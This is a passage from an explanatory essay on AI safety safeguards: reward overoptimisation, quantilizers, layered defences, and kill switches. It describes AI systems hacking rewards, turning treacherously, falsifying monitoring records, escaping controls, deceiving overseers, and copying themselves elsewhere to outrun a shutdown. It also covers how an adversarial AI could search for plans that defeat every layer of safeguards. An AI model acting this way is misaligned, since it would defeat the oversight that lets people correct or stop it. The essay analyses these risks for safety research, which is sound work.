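where σ is how much answers vary in quality and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the second term in the brackets from 7.6 to 14.5, so a thousand times as much feedback raises the limit by only 38%. They tested the predicted pattern with a large judge model, up to 300,000 comparisons and three smaller reward models, and it fitted very well. In practice, developers should let a model move further from its original behaviour only in proportion to the logarithm of the feedback they have.

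Other recent papers report similar results. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning with a reward for surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 scored answers, that reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on new feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

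It is less clear that bigger models overoptimise more. Gao and colleagues compared language models of two sizes and found that the larger one didn't. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites work in which more capable agents often exploited faulty rewards more, but also a case where a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. The amount of optimisation seems to matter more reliably than model size.

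### Rare but enormous errors

The usual precaution is to penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect on quality as stopping training early. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with size.

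Suppose the original model has a 1/t² chance of giving an answer that is mistakenly scored t, and training raises that chance to 10/t. This adds about 10 to the model's average score whatever t is. If t is 1,000, the trained model gives such an answer once in 100 times, and the KL divergence is about 0.08. If t is a million, it gives one once in 100,000 times, and the divergence is about 0.00015. So if the mistaken scores are rare and extreme enough, the model can get the same extra reward with almost no penalty, while its answers are no more useful than before. If the original chance were e⁻ᵗ, which falls much faster as t grows, the divergence would be about 10 in both cases, and the penalty would work.

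The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails, so this probably isn't happening with models like those. The proof also shows only that such behaviour would score well, not that training would find it. But many real-world quantities have heavy tails, and an agent that earns money or runs a business might get its reward from one of them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that optimisation stays useful as long as true quality has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail gets heavier, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

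### How much a designer would have to specify

Most measured failures of this kind are wasteful rather than dangerous. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when such failures become catastrophic. A robot that moves at random will probably just fall over, but a superintelligent robot trying to maximise a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to do it. The paper calls a result catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set between these two outcomes. A follow-up by the same authors, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), describes catastrophe as an AI undoing the benefits of past human activity.

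They prove a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences a safe goal must contain. In the simplest version, each outcome is either safe or unsafe. If s is the share of outcomes that are safe, a is the chance that a given outcome is achievable, and v is the chance of safety that the designer wants, the goal must contain at least

(1/a)[v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))] bits.

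The term in brackets is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The factor 1/a is there because the designer can't know in advance which outcomes the AI will be able to achieve, so the goal has to cover many alternatives.

If one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is achievable, and the designer wants 99% safety, the limit is about 9.8 million bits, or 1.2 megabytes. Developers could easily supply that much, which is about the size of a long novel. Marklund and colleagues consider a far harder case, an AI that maintains a company's software. They suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe goal might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

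So the theorem doesn't settle the matter unless we know how rare safe outcomes are. It also assumes that learning about one outcome gives no information about the others, but someone who knows that poisoning a reservoir is wrong doesn't need to be taught this separately for each poison. Marklund and colleagues argue that the burden could still be enormous even if outcomes fall into groups that are equally good or bad. They acknowledge that their results don't directly cover a system that developers train for a limited time and then freeze, which is a common way to deploy AI.

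They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Even with very little information about what people want, there is some goal and some moderate level of optimisation that does better than acting at random. But the law doesn't give that level for the goal a developer actually has.

### Quantilizers

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a design that sets the level explicitly. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute.) Its researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an AI that picks at random from good options instead of searching for the best one:

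1. A trusted source supplies possible actions, each with a probability. For example, the source might be a model of what a competent person would do.
2. The AI ranks the actions by how well it expects them to achieve its goal.
3. It picks at random from the best fraction q, keeping the source's relative probabilities.

If q is 1%, every action in the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely as in the source, and every other action becomes impossible. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the source. This holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

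Suppose one action in a million from the source is catastrophic. With q at 1%, the risk is at most 100 in a million, or 1 in 10,000 per choice. It is that high only if every catastrophic action ranks in the top 1%, which a faulty goal could cause. If a catastrophic action also scored highest under that goal, an AI that always picked the highest-scoring action from the same source would choose it every time. *Embedded Agency* compares the source to a heap of apples with one rotten one. Someone who picks at random will probably get a good apple, but searching for the most extreme apple may turn up the rotten one.

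An AI may lose little by giving up the extreme options. If the actions' scores follow a bell curve, the top 1% average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the top millionth average about 4.9. Choosing from the top millionth instead of the top 1% less than doubles the gain but raises the limit on harm 10,000 times. The AI loses more if a few actions are vastly better than the rest.

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. But choosing the best of n answers from a language model has a similar guarantee. A harmful answer can be chosen only if it is among the n, so the best of 100 answers is at most 100 times as likely to be harmful as a single answer. The guarantee is weak if the model often writes harmful answers.

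### Objections to quantilizers

A quantilizer needs a source that is already fairly safe. Human behaviour is an obvious choice, but nobody has measured how often human plans are catastrophic, and the rate surely depends on how much power the planner has. Ryan Carey's 2019 post *When to use quantilization* still gives a reason to start from human behaviour. A teacher may leave some possible failures out of the AI's goal, but is less likely to leave out mistakes that people often make. The goal could still omit rare human mistakes, and the 1/q limit matters for those.

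The limit also applies to good actions. If one human plan in a million would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q at 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking it. It can do much better than a typical person, but it can't reliably do the things people almost never manage, and those are the main attraction of superintelligence.

The risk also accumulates over repeated choices. At 1 in 10,000 per choice, the chance of at least one catastrophe is up to about 9.5% over 1,000 independent choices (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) and about 63% over 10,000. Raising q to 10% cuts the figure for 1,000 choices to about 1%, but makes the AI less useful. A quantilizer might therefore be acceptable for a few important decisions during the development of a friendly AI, but not for an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day for decades.

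Choices that depend on each other can be much riskier. Suppose five steps are harmful only in combination, and a person would take each of them 1% of the time, independently. A person would then take all five once in 10 billion attempts. If each step is the top-ranked 1% of actions, a quantilizer that chooses one step at a time takes all five every time. It could instead choose a whole plan, which restores the limit of 100 times the source's risk, but then it can't choose again as circumstances change. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but only by assuming that their harms are independent in a certain sense.

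A limited AI might also build an unlimited one to do its work. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will rarely do this if the action is very unlikely to come from the trusted source. That was reasonable in 2015, but many programmers now train AI systems for a living, so a source based on their behaviour would include this action fairly often.

Finally, a company that limits its AI may lose to competitors that don't. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, expects a general limit on optimisation to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It is more favourable to myopic training, in which developers never reward the AI for results beyond a short time limit. This gives the AI less reason to learn long schemes for gaining reward, but still lets it optimise fully over short periods. The paper cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues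 in which myopic training, combined with human approval of each step, stopped language-model agents from learning some multi-step cheats.

### Penalising side effects

Developers can also restrain an AI by penalising it for changing the world more than its task requires. Its score becomes the task score minus λ times its impact, where λ is a weight they choose. Suppose a modest plan scores 8 with an impact of 1, and a drastic plan scores 10 with an impact of 50. If λ is 0.1, the modest plan wins by 7.9 to 5. If λ is 0.01, the drastic plan wins by 9.5 to 7.99. If λ is above 8, the AI does best by doing nothing.

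Developers also have to define impact, and an imperfect definition gives the AI another rule to get round. If impact means any difference from what would have happened without the AI, curing a patient counts as impact, and the AI may have a reason to undo the cure afterwards. A quantilizer doesn't need a definition of impact, though it still needs a safe source. MIRI also mentions a version that aims for low impact only in a chosen area, so that it can still have a large effect on its task.

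### Are today's systems strong optimisers?

All of this may matter less if real AI systems don't pursue any one goal very hard. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a systematic error, or bias. A model that gives a different wrong answer each time has variance. They measured

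incoherence = variance/(bias² + variance),

which is 0 if all the error is systematic and 1 if it is all inconsistent.

On science questions, programming tasks and safety tests, the models made less consistent errors the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain it. They concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, ordinary fail-safes have a better chance of working, because random failures aren't aimed at getting around them.

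Larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as consistent or less so. The models tested were the leading ones of summer 2025 and are now well out of date.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the measure describes only the errors a model still makes. A model that hardly ever fails could still score close to 1, and the score would reveal little about how well it pursues a goal when it succeeds. The critique also points out that AI companies are working hard to build systems that can carry out long, difficult projects. One of the paper's authors replied in a comment that the companies are reducing the total error, not the share of it that is consistent, and apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post. Hägele and colleagues have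 since revised it, and say their method needs tasks with a clearly defined right answer, so it can't reveal much about hidden goals.

Models also differ in how closely they keep to a goal. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026), four models played the board game Risk. Google's Gemini explicitly mentioned the final objective in 58.5% of its saved plans, while the other three did so in less than 4%. Across all the models, players gained an average of about 5.2 territories on turns when they mentioned the objective and 4.1 on other turns. This might be because a player close to winning both gains territory more easily and thinks more about the end of the game. But if focusing on the goal does help, companies have a reason to train for it.

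Inconsistent systems can also produce strong optimisation when people select among their results. Suppose a company runs an agent 1,000 times on the same task and keeps the result with the highest automatic score. If the agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of cheating the scoring on each run, there is about a 63% chance that it cheats at least once, and the company will probably keep a cheating result. If the company instead picks at random from the ten highest-scoring results, as a quantilizer would, the chance of keeping a cheating result is at most about 10%.

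## Combining several imperfect safeguards

All the safeguards described so far can fail. A box can have a fault, an AI can be certain of the wrong thing, and a quantilizer only makes a catastrophe less likely. When engineers can't make one safeguard perfect, they usually install several, so that if one fails, another can still work. Nuclear engineers call this defence in depth.

### Five levels in a nuclear power station

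The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes five levels in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996):

1. Careful design and construction keep faults rare.
2. Control systems and inspections detect abnormal operation and correct it.
3. Emergency systems stop a fault from damaging the reactor core.
4. If an accident is worse than the designers planned for, staff try to limit it and keep the radioactive material inside the containment building.
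5. If the material escapes anyway, the authorities shelter or evacuate people nearby.

The levels should be independent, so that a failure at one doesn't weaken the next. This is hard because a flood or fire can cause an accident and also destroy the equipment for dealing with it. Engineers therefore keep back-up systems physically apart and use different kinds of equipment for the same job, so that a single fire or design mistake can't disable them all.

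A common-cause failure is one event or weakness that defeats several safeguards at once. At Fukushima in 2011, the power station's structure withstood the earthquake, but the tsunami bypassed several layers of safety. It flooded the diesel generators that supplied emergency power and some of the batteries that backed them up, according to the IAEA's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*. Three reactor cores melted. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) warns that small reactors on one site may be more prone to common-cause failures, partly because they may share a control room.

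### Turchin's four levels for AI

Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, uses a nuclear power station as the model for containing an AI. He collects more than 50 ideas and arranges them in four levels:

1. **Fail-safe design.** The AI's goals and structure keep failures mild. For example, it halts or reports an error when something goes wrong.
2. **Limited capability.** Developers prevent unlimited self-improvement, and automatic circuit breakers stop the AI if it seems to be turning against them.
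3. **Isolation.** The AI runs in a sealed environment with little or no access to the outside world.
4. **Outside measures.** If the AI escapes, people try to stop it from outside, for example by shutting down parts of the internet. This is the last hope.

Turchin relies mostly on the second level. The circuit breakers are meant to catch what Bostrom called a treacherous turn, when an AI that has been cooperating starts to work against its owners. Like Yudkowsky's unalterable record of an AI's thoughts, a program that monitors the AI's reasoning might catch the decision to hide something before the AI can act on it. The program might have only a millisecond to do this, and the reasoning has to be readable. Turchin noted in 2021 that the reasoning of most neural networks was opaque. Many models now reason in words, which helps, though the words may leave out what matters.

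He expects much less from the outer levels. He thinks people have probably already failed if they need the box, and he gives isolation about a 10% chance of stopping a malevolent AI. The fourth level is weaker than its nuclear equivalent, because radioactive contamination thins out with distance and time, while an escaped AI gains resources.

If four independent layers each fail 10% of the time, they all fail together once in 10,000. Turchin also tries a more pessimistic assumption, that about 30 measures each fail 90% of the time. The chance that all of them fail is then 4.2% (0.9³⁰). But this calculation is valid only if the measures are independent, and many of Turchin's depend on the same monitoring programs or the same operators. Suppose the 30 measures fell into five independent groups, and the measures within each group always failed together. The chance of total failure would then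 be 59% (0.9⁵).

The risk adds up each time people use the AI, as it does with a quantilizer, so Turchin recommends using a powerful AI as rarely as possible and giving most work to narrower systems.

He concludes that many independent measures could probably contain a human-level AI for a limited number of uses, but might well fail to contain a superintelligence. He guesses that an AI equal to about ten people working together might be safe to run, and that one equal to more than a thousand would break most of the defences. The measures are useful mainly for stopping a human-level AI from becoming a superintelligence. They could therefore serve as scaffolding for the project that installs them but, like an oracle's box, they do nothing about other projects.

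### What one shared weakness does to the odds

Suppose an AI company has five independent layers that each fail 10% of the time. All five fail together with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000. Now add a 2% chance of a common-cause failure that defeats all five. The total becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.02,

which is about 2,000 times higher.

Adding a sixth layer of the same quality barely helps. The chance that all the layers fail independently falls to one in a million, but the total risk stays at about 2%. Halving the chance of the common-cause failure would halve the total risk.

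For an AI company, the common cause might be a bug in software that every layer uses, an administrator who can switch off all the layers, or a manager who orders staff to switch them off because a deadline is close. A diagram of the safeguards might show five separate boxes and leave out all of these causes.

### Why a planning adversary is worse than chance

The figure of one in 100,000 applies to accidents that happen independently of the safeguards. A tsunami is no more likely when the generators are down for maintenance, but an AI trying to escape might wait for that moment. It would look for a case in which every layer fails, and could try to cause it.

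Suppose one escape plan in 100,000 would get past all five layers. An AI that picked a plan at random would almost certainly fail, but one that could assess a million independent plans before acting would almost certainly find one that works. A hostile oracle would find a dangerous proposal on a long enough list in the same way. Turchin acknowledges a similar objection, which he connects with Yudkowsky. A strong enough optimiser may get through every stage or bypass them all, so multiplying the stages' separate failure rates is misleading.

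However, the calculation assumes that the AI can tell in advance which plans will work. If it has to try them, its first attempt has a 99,999 in 100,000 chance of failing, and the layer that stops it can alert people. Layers are therefore much better protection against an AI that knows little about them. This is probably the best argument for Turchin's conclusion, because a human-level AI might have to guess how its safeguards work, while a superintelligence might be able to work it out in advance.

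People who guard nuclear sites already face adversaries who plan. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out that the barriers around a site aren't independent layers, because they only detect or delay an intruder and someone still has to respond. If no guards come, adding more fences only delays the intruder longer. Alarms on an AI have the same weakness if they all depend on the same few people to act.

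### Safety techniques that fail under the same conditions

Safeguards can also fail together with no adversary involved, because they depend on the same assumption. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, look for shared assumptions in seven techniques for aligning AI. Most of these techniques shape an AI's behaviour and are not fail-safes, but the same question arises, which is whether the others will still work if one fails. Dung and Mai consider seven conditions that could defeat many techniques:

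- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety, for example by accepting a less capable system.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** AI systems learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- **Collusion:** AI systems work together to undermine safety measures.
- **Spread:** training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
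- **Checking:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation:** an AI behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

In the first two techniques, developers train a model on ratings that people or another AI give its answers. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two AIs argue and a person picks the winner. In representation engineering, developers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into easier ones for AI helpers, trains the helpers to match the combined result, and repeats the process.

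"Yes" in the table means the condition could defeat the technique. "Unclear" means either that Dung and Mai are unsure or that their own table and text disagree, as they do about deception and collusion in iterated amplification.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spread | Checking | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
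| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | Yes |

The three techniques in the top rows are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models, but they share five of the seven conditions. A company that used all three would therefore have much less protection than three independent techniques would give. Dangerous generalisation threatens every technique except Scientist AI, so Dung and Mai consider it one of the most pressing research problems.

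They recommend publicly funded work on Scientist AI and iterated amplification, because private companies are unlikely to accept the cost. They also want researchers to find out whether debate can work alongside ordinary training and representation engineering, since debate could expose deception and representation engineering could cover most of the other conditions. This pair looks good when the conditions occur one at a time. But both techniques could fail if AI systems were deceptive and also inclined to collude, and an AI that pretends to be aligned seems fairly likely to collude.

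Dung and Mai also recommend often choosing a technique that fails under different conditions, even if it is less reliable. Suppose a company's existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. If the company adds a second one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first does too, both will fail 5% of the time. If it instead adds one that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, both will fail 3% of the time. Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve. For example, developers could switch to Thornley's agents, which have no preference about how long they run, if resistance to shutdown became a serious problem.

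Dung and Mai based the comparison on argument and earlier research, not on tests, and they call it exploratory. A "yes" in the table means only that the chance of failure is not negligible, so nobody can use it to calculate a joint failure rate. They leave out monitoring and other ways to limit harm from a misaligned AI, though they think these would add a good deal of protection because they work so differently. For instance, a power switch still works on a model that has generalised badly, as long as someone notices in time.

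### Evidence that two safeguards fail independently

Software engineers once hoped to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote on the results. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed 27 versions from two universities. Each version was extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

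One possible reason safeguards fail together is that some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose two safeguards each miss 1% of easy cases and 19% of hard ones, and half of all cases are hard. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are otherwise independent, both miss a case about 1.8% of the time, instead of the 1% expected with full independence.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested combinations of safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. The test set included 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of these. If their errors were independent, about 1.1% would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

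Yang converts such results into an effective number of layers,

n = ln P / ln g,

where P is how often all the safeguards miss together and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. The two judges count as about 1.3 layers, and the rules with one judge as about 2.1. Using a judge from a different company brought no clear advantage. Nor did a safeguard's accuracy on its own predict how much it would add. An upgrade reduced the rules' miss rate by 20%, but everything extra that the upgraded rules caught was something the judges would have caught anyway.

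Yang reports that the test found no connection between the rules' misses and the judges' misses, but there were too few joint misses to rule one out. For one pair, the odds that one safeguard missed an action could have been anywhere from a third as high to ten times as high when the other had missed it. The rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in an area they weren't written for, and the test didn't include an adversary adapting to the safeguards.

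Joint failures are hard to measure because good safeguards seldom fail together. A few hundred tests can show that a layer fails about 10% of the time, but engineers would need about 300,000 realistic tests without a single joint failure to show with 95% confidence that five layers fail together no more than once in 100,000. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. Similarly, the IAEA considers it achievable to keep a reactor's chance of severe core damage below 1 in 100,000 a year, but says that much smaller figures would be hard to validate.

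Good evidence would therefore require several kinds of test. Engineers could run two safeguards on the same cases and compare how often both fail with how often they would if their failures were independent, separately for easy and hard cases. They could disable one layer to check that the others still work, and look for staff, software, power supplies or training data that the layers share. They would then need a capable adversary who knows the design to attack the whole system. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, warn that tests of whether two safeguards fail on the same inputs don't predict how the complete system will perform under attack.

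Even a good test result would apply only to adversaries about as capable as the ones tested. Turchin points out that nobody can test a superintelligence without the risk of losing control of it, so developers have to test their safeguards on weaker systems. Safeguards that fail independently against those systems might still all fail against a more capable one.

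## Emergency shutdown from outside

If an AI gets past every safeguard its developer installed, people outside the company may have to stop it. Turchin called this the last hope, while Brian Clegg thought people could simply shut down the power station. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying of robots that people will "always have something to stop them". But a powerful AI runs across many computers, so Axios concludes there is no single plug to pull.

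Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that one big switch can stop every machine in a factory. But he called the AI version "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

### Where a kill switch could go

An AI needs chips and power to run, software to act through, and network connections to reach anything outside its own data centre. People could interrupt any of these. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji call them levels of intervention in *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Whoever has technical control at a given level may not be the AI's developer. For example, one company might own the servers and another the cables that connect them to the internet.

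A switch can be narrow or broad at any level. A network engineer could block one internet address or thousands, and a data centre's staff could disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broad switches are more likely to reach all of the AI, but they cut off other customers using the same equipment.

The right switch depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company that runs it can block that person's access. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, people may need to use several broad switches at once, each with a different owner. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, officials need to know where an incident is coming from and the least disruptive measure that would stop it before they order a shutdown. They also need to know who controls that measure, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. By contrast, engineers at refineries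 and chemical plants, which also have emergency shutdown systems, know in advance which processes to stop.

After AI agents escaped their intended controls in July 2026 and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, OpenAI overhauled its emergency procedures. Axios reports that the company now uses an AI to monitor the agents' reasoning and wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic switch saves the time people would need to decide. But it has the same weakness as Turchin's monitoring programs, because an agent's written reasoning may leave out what matters.

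### Chips that need permission to run

Nitzberg suggests building a dead man's switch into every data-centre chip. The authorities would send each chip a message every minute, and the chip would stop if the message didn't arrive. If the chip instead waited for a signal to stop, it would keep running whenever an AI or a broken cable blocked that signal. The switch doesn't depend on the AI obeying a shutdown command, and in an extreme emergency the authorities could stop every chip without knowing which ones the AI was using.

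The drawback is that any fault in the signal also stops the chips. If one message in a million went missing, a single chip would stop by mistake about once every two years, and a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 144 mistaken stops a day. Engineers could prevent most of these stops by letting a chip run for ten minutes without a message, but that would also give a dangerous AI ten more minutes to act.

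The sender of the messages would also become an attractive target. Anyone who could block the messages everywhere could shut down much of the world's computing, and an AI that learned to forge them could keep its own chips running. Chips without the feature would stay in use for years, and every major chipmaker, including those in rival countries, would have to adopt it.

### A ladder of six responses

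*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines whether US authorities could stop an AI by cutting its electricity. It treats this as the last of six responses because cutting power is the most costly and least precise.

| Response | Who has to act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the AI | The developer, or the company using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody watches closely enough |
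| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its passwords | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Many private companies | One missed connection leaves a way out, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
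| 6. Cut the grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

According to the report, agents in tests have already shown signs of being able to avoid monitoring, and have acquired and used accounts their operators didn't know about. The first two responses are vulnerable to both behaviors.

In the fifth response, small chances of failure add up quickly. If a data centre has 20 connections to the outside world and the authorities have an independent 95% chance of closing each one, their chance of closing them all is only about 36% (0.95²⁰).

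Cutting the power matters only if the first five responses fail. Colgan and colleagues describe four ways this could happen:

- The developer doesn't want to act, for commercial or legal reasons.
- The developer can't act, because the AI is running outside its control.
- The AI has turned the developer's own passwords and monitoring against it.
- People can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control.

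A capable AI could cause each of the four, for instance by deceiving or threatening the people who would order a shutdown, or by sending them false monitoring data. Colgan and colleagues conclude that an adversarial AI would try to make all four happen together. That combination may therefore be less unlikely than it seems, and the AI could be a common cause of failure for the ladder's six nominally separate safeguards.

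### When cutting the power might help

The report describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a leading AI model and adapts it for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on rented computers in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and starts extracting payments from them. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong because the agent has been falsifying the records. The developer of the original model can't stop the agent either, because its licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or the computers.

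Colgan and colleagues chose a middle-sized emergency because in a milder one, somebody would probably turn the agent off by ordinary means, and in one that threatened civilisation, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. The power cut is most relevant between these extremes, when a moderately dangerous AI is running on computers that people can identify and can't quickly re-establish itself elsewhere.

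The last condition excludes a lot. The report acknowledges that some agents already seem able to move rapidly to almost any device, and that pulling the plug is unlikely to work on them. It helps only if

time to detect + time to order + time to cut < time to re-establish elsewhere.

Suppose officials need a day to get a court order after they find the AI, and the data centre then runs on its generators for another day. If the AI's files take up two terabytes and its connection carries ten gigabits a second, it could copy them elsewhere in about 27 minutes. Finding enough suitable computers to run the copy may be harder if the model is large. But running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so many more places could run a copy than could have trained the original.

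### Why the power would stay on

Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons an order to cut the power could fail today, including the difficulty of finding the AI, backup power at the site, and uncertainty about the law and about which institution should act.

Finding the AI could be hard because the sites that can run a model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that can train one. An agent with accounts at several cloud companies might also be running at more than one of them, so officials who found one site couldn't assume it was the only one.

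Data centres have backup power because their customers expect them to keep running through a blackout. In two recent events that the report describes, data centres lost their connection to the grid and kept running on backup power. It works just as well when the power is cut deliberately, so anyone trying to shut down a data centre this way would also have to turn off the generators and batteries on site. An operator willing to do that could switch off the servers instead, so cutting grid power is useful mainly when the operator can't or won't help.

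Electricity law doesn't provide for this kind of emergency. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules don't account for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, or for the possibility that a program running in one building could endanger people thousands of miles away. Colgan and colleagues find that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly enough. If the companies involved refused to act, the realistic route to a shutdown would be through the courts, with the grid "at best a weak backstop".

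This finding concerns American law, which Congress could change. A new law could name an official who may order a disconnection and require data centres to give that official a way to turn off the backup power too. But it couldn't make a hidden AI easy to find, and it couldn't reach computers in another country. Colgan and colleagues don't propose a law, but they criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to stop it.

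### Stopping an AI that has spread around the world

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local kill switch is probably "technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable. He called a global shutdown "an almost impossible thing to do". He thinks local measures could be enough for incidents like those seen so far.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and on its own if an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe.

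The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics below. At its strongest, the pulse could induce about 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, enough to destroy many small components. But a building with metal siding and no windows would reduce that to about 50 volts, and data centres may have similar protection. Nobody can know how well the pulse would work without trying it.

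Vermeer estimates that one explosion produces a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 warheads, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and retaliate. The pulse could also wreck the power grids and communications that people would need to fight whatever was left of the AI. If the AI had shielded machines or backups, the attack might hurt people more than it hurt the AI. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold.

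Shutting down the internet could stop an AI from copying itself further and coordinating its copies. Vermeer looks at three ways to do this:

- **Stop the largest network companies from routing traffic.** This might make most of the internet unreachable, but the US government would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- **Take down the system that translates website names into numerical addresses.** Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
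- **Physically disconnect the main exchange points and undersea cables.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 existing or planned cables, and private and satellite links would survive.

All three would do great harm, because hospitals, banks, emergency services and power companies depend on the internet. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every computer it had reached, and organise this without the internet.

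Vermeer's third option is to use specialised AI tools against the rogue AI. Some would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power it needs, while others would find and delete its copies. This would do less damage than a nuclear pulse if it worked, but the tools are speculative. People might also lose control of them, because a program that could outcompete a rogue AI on computers all over the world would be hard to switch off.

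He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread globally, and that the main priority is to prevent that spread. Emergency shutdown therefore gives little support to the claim that fail-safes can prevent extinction, because it works worst against the AI most likely to cause it. It is more promising as scaffolding, since the systems that exist while researchers work on alignment may still be confined to a few known data centres.

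### The AI Kill Switch Act

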